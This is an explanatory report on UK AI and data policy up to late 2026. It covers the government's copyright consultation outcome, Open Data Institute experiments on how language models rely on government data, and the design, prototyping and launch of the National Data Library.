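Simperl and Majithia did not specify a rate, who would pay, who would collect the money or who would decide which sources were trusted. They also did not define AI-generated content, so it is unclear whether the term would cover an article that a chatbot drafted and a journalist half rewrote. The government met the same difficulty when it consulted on labelling, where many respondents wanted different rules for wholly AI-generated and AI-assisted work. Under a more specific French proposal, which the ODI had cited in 2024,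 AI companies would pay a tax to a collective management organisation when they built something using works whose origin they could not identify.

### The March 2026 report and after

The UK Government published its report on 18 March 2026. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation rejected option 3. Many people in the creative industries feared that AI would learn from their work without payment and then compete with them. Some AI developers and researchers disliked the option because other countries had looser rules. Many responses repeated or built on template letters, so the total is better evidence of organised opposition than of wider public opinion.

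Ministers dropped their preference for an exception with an opt-out and adopted no other option. They wrote that they had too little evidence about whether copyright reform would attract significant AI investment. Copying protected works in the UK for commercial training therefore still requires a licence (Simmons & Simmons, *A masterclass in can-kicking*, 2026).

The government planned to develop best practice on disclosing training data and to stay out of the licensing market for now. This fell short of the mandatory reporting and active support for collective bargaining that the ODI had asked for in 2024. It also fell short of what a Lords committee had recommended 12 days earlier. According to Wired-Gov, the committee wanted a legal duty to disclose training data and advised against a copyright exception with an opt-out.

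Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, colleagues of Simperl at King's, have gone further than she has on copyright. Their February 2026 policy brief, *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, argues that opt-outs cannot correct the imbalance of power between creators and major AI developers. It calls for government support for collective representation, including for creators who do not belong to an established organisation.

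Ministers had still not decided on a disclosure duty by late August 2026, when they replied to Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. They said they were considering what information copyright owners would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister Ian Murray that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject after departments were reorganised.

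The courts may settle part of the question first. The picture agency Getty Images lost its UK copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argued that Stability's image model was itself an infringing article brought into the UK. If the judges accept that argument, a developer could be liable in the UK for a model it trained abroad, even without new legislation.

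## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the National Data Library

The government's own information raises fewer copyright problems. Anyone can reuse the text on its main website, gov.uk, under an open licence, and can download most datasets listed on data.gov.uk without asking permission. Simperl and the ODI have concentrated instead on whether AI systems can find and interpret this information. They tested this in 2024, and the results became the main evidence for what they asked of the Action Plan and the National Data Library.

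### Two experiments with government data

For *The UK government as a data provider for AI*, Majithia, Simperl and two colleagues at the Open Data Institute tested two kinds of public information: guidance on government websites, such as the rules on who can claim Child Benefit, and statistics in datasets listed on data.gov.uk.

The first experiment used machine unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts. The researchers made a selection of models "forget" government websites and compared their answers with those of the original models. Inaccuracy rose by 42.6% in relative terms, so a model that had made 100 errors would now make about 143. Some of the altered models gave wrong information about eligibility for Child Benefit. Answers to niche questions depended more heavily on government pages, according to the Open Source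 Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI*.

Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for training a new model without those pages. It can also worsen a model's answers on related subjects, in which case the figure overstates the contribution of gov.uk. The result is good evidence that models depend on government guidance, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

In the second experiment, models gave the correct data.gov.uk statistic in only five of 195 queries. Yet the Open Data Institute found that Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for training, had collected 13,556 pages from the site by April 2024. The models probably did poorly because data.gov.uk mostly links to data held elsewhere. A crawler that saves one of its pages gets a dataset's title and description but may never open the spreadsheet containing the figures. Better descriptions alone would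 not add those figures to the training data.

Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and tested what the models had retained from training. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which Simperl co-authored, tested 11 newer models on questions about government services. The questions were part of a set of 22,066 question-and-answer pairs that an AI model had written from gov.uk pages.

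A second model scored each response by splitting it into separate claims and checking each one against the facts in the expected answer. If the expected answer contains four facts and a response makes six claims, three of which match, then half of the claims are supported (precision) and the response covers three-quarters of the facts (recall). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.6.

Without sample answers to imitate, the models had average scores between 0.75 and 0.87. Most responses scored above the average, but some did very badly. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions, so people would have had little warning of a bad answer. The scores may also be too generous. The top model made about 17 more claims per response than the expected answer contained, yet a response can score 0.87 only if at least 77% of its claims match the expected answer. The researchers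 did find close agreement with human judgements in a sample of 100 outputs.

None of these tests let a model search the web, as many AI systems now do, so the five-in-195 result is a poor guide to the answers people get today. A model that can search doesn't need to recall a burglary figure, but it has to find the right file and interpret the columns, which makes good dataset descriptions more important. *OGD4All* (2026) presents a system for questions about government map data that searches dataset descriptions by meaning and rejects questions the data cannot answer. The paper blames inadequate metadata, the information that describes a dataset, for keeping people from using open data.

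### The ODI's response to the Action Plan

The ODI responded to the Action Plan on the day the government published it, and supported the central idea of making public data available for AI. In an article for CILIP, the UK's library and information association, the ODI explained that it had wanted the National Data Library to begin with high-quality public data, cultural heritage and trusted research environments. Trusted research environments are secure systems in which approved researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking copies away.

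The ODI also found gaps in the Action Plan. The plan did not explain how the public would help shape the library, and it set no formal standards for checking the quality of data or recording its provenance (where it came from and how it has changed). Funding was unclear, and the plan included no specific investment in start-ups that prepare and check data for AI. The ODI was also surprised that the plan did not mention the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

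This response has no named author, but Simperl repeated its criticisms about public involvement, standards and start-ups in her Computer Weekly article with Majithia.

Both texts recommended a ten-year National Data Infrastructure Roadmap covering interoperable systems, AI-ready datasets and technologies that protect privacy. The history of data.gov.uk is a good argument for planning that far ahead. The site opened in 2010, and its maintainers later moved on to other priorities. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) reported that more than 30% of the site's links were broken by June 2026. Neither text gave the roadmap milestones or a budget, or named the part of government responsible for it. Without these, ministers could publish a roadmap and still fail to maintain the data.

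### The library design of January 2025

Meroño-Peñuela, Massey, Newman and Simperl set out a more detailed plan in *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science*. They advised the government to combine existing systems rather than build one huge database. Public bodies would keep their own data, and the library would add shared descriptions and tools for checking quality.

One of the paper's examples is "Spend over £500", a monthly list of a public body's payments. A council publishing such a list would begin with a catalogue entry in DCAT, a standard dataset-description vocabulary that data.gov.uk already accepts. The entry gives the title, publisher, licence and a permanent identifier. Because every publisher uses the same names for these fields, one search can cover many catalogues.

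The catalogue entry records that the dataset exists, but not how software should read it. Croissant adds that information in four layers. The first covers general details such as the licence, the second lists the files, the third describes how their contents are organised, and the fourth gives the meaning of each column. A program could use the fourth layer to identify "amt" as an amount in pounds. It could then load the payments without a programmer writing special code for this council.

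The council could also identify each supplier by a web address. If other public bodies agreed to use the same address, software could link the council's payments to the supplier's other public contracts, creating a knowledge graph. A researcher could then find every company paid by both a council and a hospital without matching thousands of differently spelled names by hand.

Next, the library's tools would check the list itself for problems such as missing months or a payment a thousand times larger than the rest. They would add the results to the description, and a dashboard would show which datasets were ready for AI. Users could report errors in a standard form, which would help the library's staff see which problems were most urgent.

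Some payments, perhaps to foster carers, could identify individuals, so the council could leave them out of the public file and keep the full records under its own control. The authors recommended machine-readable labels stating who is responsible for personal data, why they collected it and what others may do with it. They also suggested federation, in which organisations share access to data without moving it all to one place, with Solid as one possible component. The labels could reduce the work of checking that a project is lawful, but the council would still need secure systems and a person to decide who gets access, because labels could not stop someone from misusing the records.

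Another of the paper's examples shows that a publisher can follow the standard and still leave out what users need to know. An entry for live traffic data is in a format that data.gov.uk accepts, but its licence field reads "No license provided". The authors also described UK open data as "of high quality", which the ODI's own prototype contradicted 14 months later.

### Ten reflections from a symposium

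King's held a symposium on the library in June 2025. *Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit* (Worth, Gurumoorthy and Simperl, 2025) summarises it in ten points. Because the article reports what speakers said, it is weaker evidence of Simperl's own views than the technical paper.

Speakers made several points that supported the paper's design. They wanted the library to connect existing collections, reuse proven systems and make AI readiness a core principle. They thought "library" was a suitable name for lasting research infrastructure. They also wanted the library to go beyond health data, and one project had already collected about 130 requests for datasets in areas including education and the environment.

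Speakers wanted a useful first version of the library soon, followed by decades of experiment and improvement. They also wanted local authorities, civil society and individuals to have more say. They pointed out that the UK still lacked some basic open data, including data on companies and postcodes. The council in the earlier example would need the company data to identify its suppliers.

The last point, on finance, is the hardest to reconcile with the ODI's other aims. Speakers suggested charging different prices for different uses, and paying individuals for their data. Charges could fund maintenance, but they could also exclude the start-ups and universities that Simperl wants the library to help. A free basic service with charges for heavy commercial use might avoid this, though someone would have to decide what counts as heavy use.

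### The NDL-Lite prototype

The ODI released a prototype called NDL-Lite in March 2026. In *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library*, it complained that the government's project had remained "mostly abstract". The ODI's team collected open data from six government sources and restructured it according to the institute's framework for AI-ready data. Simperl and her colleagues had developed that framework in *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026). It covers technical preparation, standards, legal compliance and responsible collection.

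News reports described the prototype as holding more than 100,000 datasets. Simperl's article *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* put it at 38 gigabytes and over 100,000 files, which may mean fewer datasets because one dataset can contain many files. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that processing the data took four months.

The prototype worked well for some tasks. An AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, combined data on electric vehicle chargers with records of parliamentary debates. In under a minute it produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging.

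Crime data was much harder to use. A search for crime statistics found files that looked relevant, but many were releases from individual local authorities. Horton (2026), in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI*, reported that the files labelled "crime" could not be combined because they followed no shared standard. This made it difficult to follow recorded crimes through to charges or convictions. An important Home Office dataset had not been updated since 2018, and the team could not get the newer version through the Office for National Statistics' API.

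When official data was this hard to use, the agents turned to news articles or commercial databases. Simperl warned that AI tools would increasingly use whichever sources were easiest to access, "rather than those that are most reliable". The examples make the danger credible, but she does not say in the article how often agents abandoned official data or how many more errors they made as a result.

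The Office for National Statistics' datasets had no detailed metadata attached, but Simperl wrote that clear titles and consistent formats made them easy to find and use. For many departments, renaming files and standardising dates may therefore be a better first step than adopting several new metadata vocabularies.

The experience of the data scientist Hannah Ritchie independently supports the ODI's diagnosis. She built a website of UK statistics in her free time because official figures were scattered and the latest versions were hard to find. She estimated that the government could do the same with one or two staff for about £100,000 a year (Ritchie, 2026, *UK by Numbers*).

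NDL-Lite is weaker evidence about the cost of a full library. The ODI concluded that it was "not difficult to get started", but NDL-Lite used only open data and so avoided having to control access to sensitive records. It also gathered copies in one place, whereas the January 2025 paper had recommended leaving data with the organisations that hold it. A central copy is easier to standardise but goes out of date unless someone keeps replacing it. Linking to the data where it is held gives users the current version, as long as publishers maintain the links.

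### What the government has built

In January 2026 the government announced that it had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions. The library was at an early stage. According to the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), officials had finished their preliminary research, reviewed reports by the ODI and others, and launched five trial projects. They had also committed over £100 million to the library, which partly answered the ODI's complaint about funding.

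The count of 38 is compatible with what the ODI found two months later, because a department can complete an action by publishing guidance even if the datasets remain unusable. The government had published DSIT's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI*, but departments still had to apply them.

The library opened in June 2026 as a relaunched data.gov.uk. Ian Murray, then digital minister, called it "the top skin for what we've already got" in an interview with the journalist James O'Malley. In O'Malley's *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, Murray said the first stage was to repair links and make datasets interoperable, and that later stages would add datasets and let businesses build on them.

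Murray also said he would rely on "more carrot than stick" to persuade departments to improve their data. O'Malley thought this was the launch's biggest missed opportunity, since the library's team had no power to make other departments publish data or follow its standards. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reports that several permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, told researchers that the main barriers to sharing data were perceived risk and weak incentives, not the law. The technical standards that Simperl recommends would not remove these barriers unless departments had a reason to adopt them.

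By October 2026 the library had over 80 new pages that grouped data by topic, and it listed more than 46,000 other datasets, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). In November its staff reported that they had cut broken links to about 7%. Much of the reduction came from removing 60,818 dead links, which saves people time but does not restore the missing data.

The staff have also begun to redesign the automated systems that supply about 80% of the listings. The current systems cannot accurately show when a dataset was created or updated. An AI agent needs that information to avoid using a file from 2018 as if it were current. This work addresses Simperl's main request, to repair the underlying data before producing more strategy papers.

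Responsibility for the library has since moved from DSIT to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The library's expert advisory group ended in September 2026 after a year, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). None of the 11 members was listed as representing the ODI.

### Rival designs and privacy

The best-known alternative plan came from the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), written with The Entrepreneurs Network. It divided the work into three phases over five years, with the first actions due within six months. In its *National Data Library*, the Open Data Institute (ODI) welcomed the report's detail and was pleased that it cited the ODI's work. The government could combine the two plans by following a five-year schedule for the library within a ten-year roadmap for data in general.

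The disagreement about where to begin is clearer. *Delivering an effective National Data Library*, a white paper from a competition run by Wellcome and the Economic and Social Research Council, argued that the library needed a clear vision before anyone could design it. The ODI preferred to build a prototype and improve it. For open data, the ODI has the better argument, because broken links and misleading titles need fixing whatever the library becomes. But the government has to settle the purpose first when the data is personal, because the purpose determines which records it may lawfully link and who may see them.

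Privacy objections mostly concern what the library might become. It currently offers only aggregated, non-personal data, but Murray told O'Malley that a fully developed version could also bring together the personal data that public bodies hold. He also spoke of making money from public data. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) draws on ten focus groups and ten interviews held in early 2025. Participants wanted clear information about who could access which data, and why.

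The ODI has mainly answered such concerns with technology. Besides trusted research environments and Solid, it has recommended synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) and federated learning. With federated learning, for example, several hospitals could train a shared model on their own computers and exchange updates to the model instead of patient records. Both methods reduce the need to share personal data, although synthetic records can resemble those of real people too closely, and model updates can reveal something about the records used in training.

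These methods do not resolve the question that the focus groups raised. Patients might still object to a company profiting from a model, even if the company trained it without seeing any patient's records. The ODI came closer by calling for public oversight and for people to help design the library, but it did not say whether the public should be able to veto a use of the data.

The library's first practical test may be a project in Leeds, Hammersmith and Fulham, and the Liverpool City Region that explores linking children's health, education and childcare records. The government has promised to share detailed data only with the services that need it. O'Malley found that the project had little connection to the library beyond its theme, and that the linked records would probably be held on separate systems.
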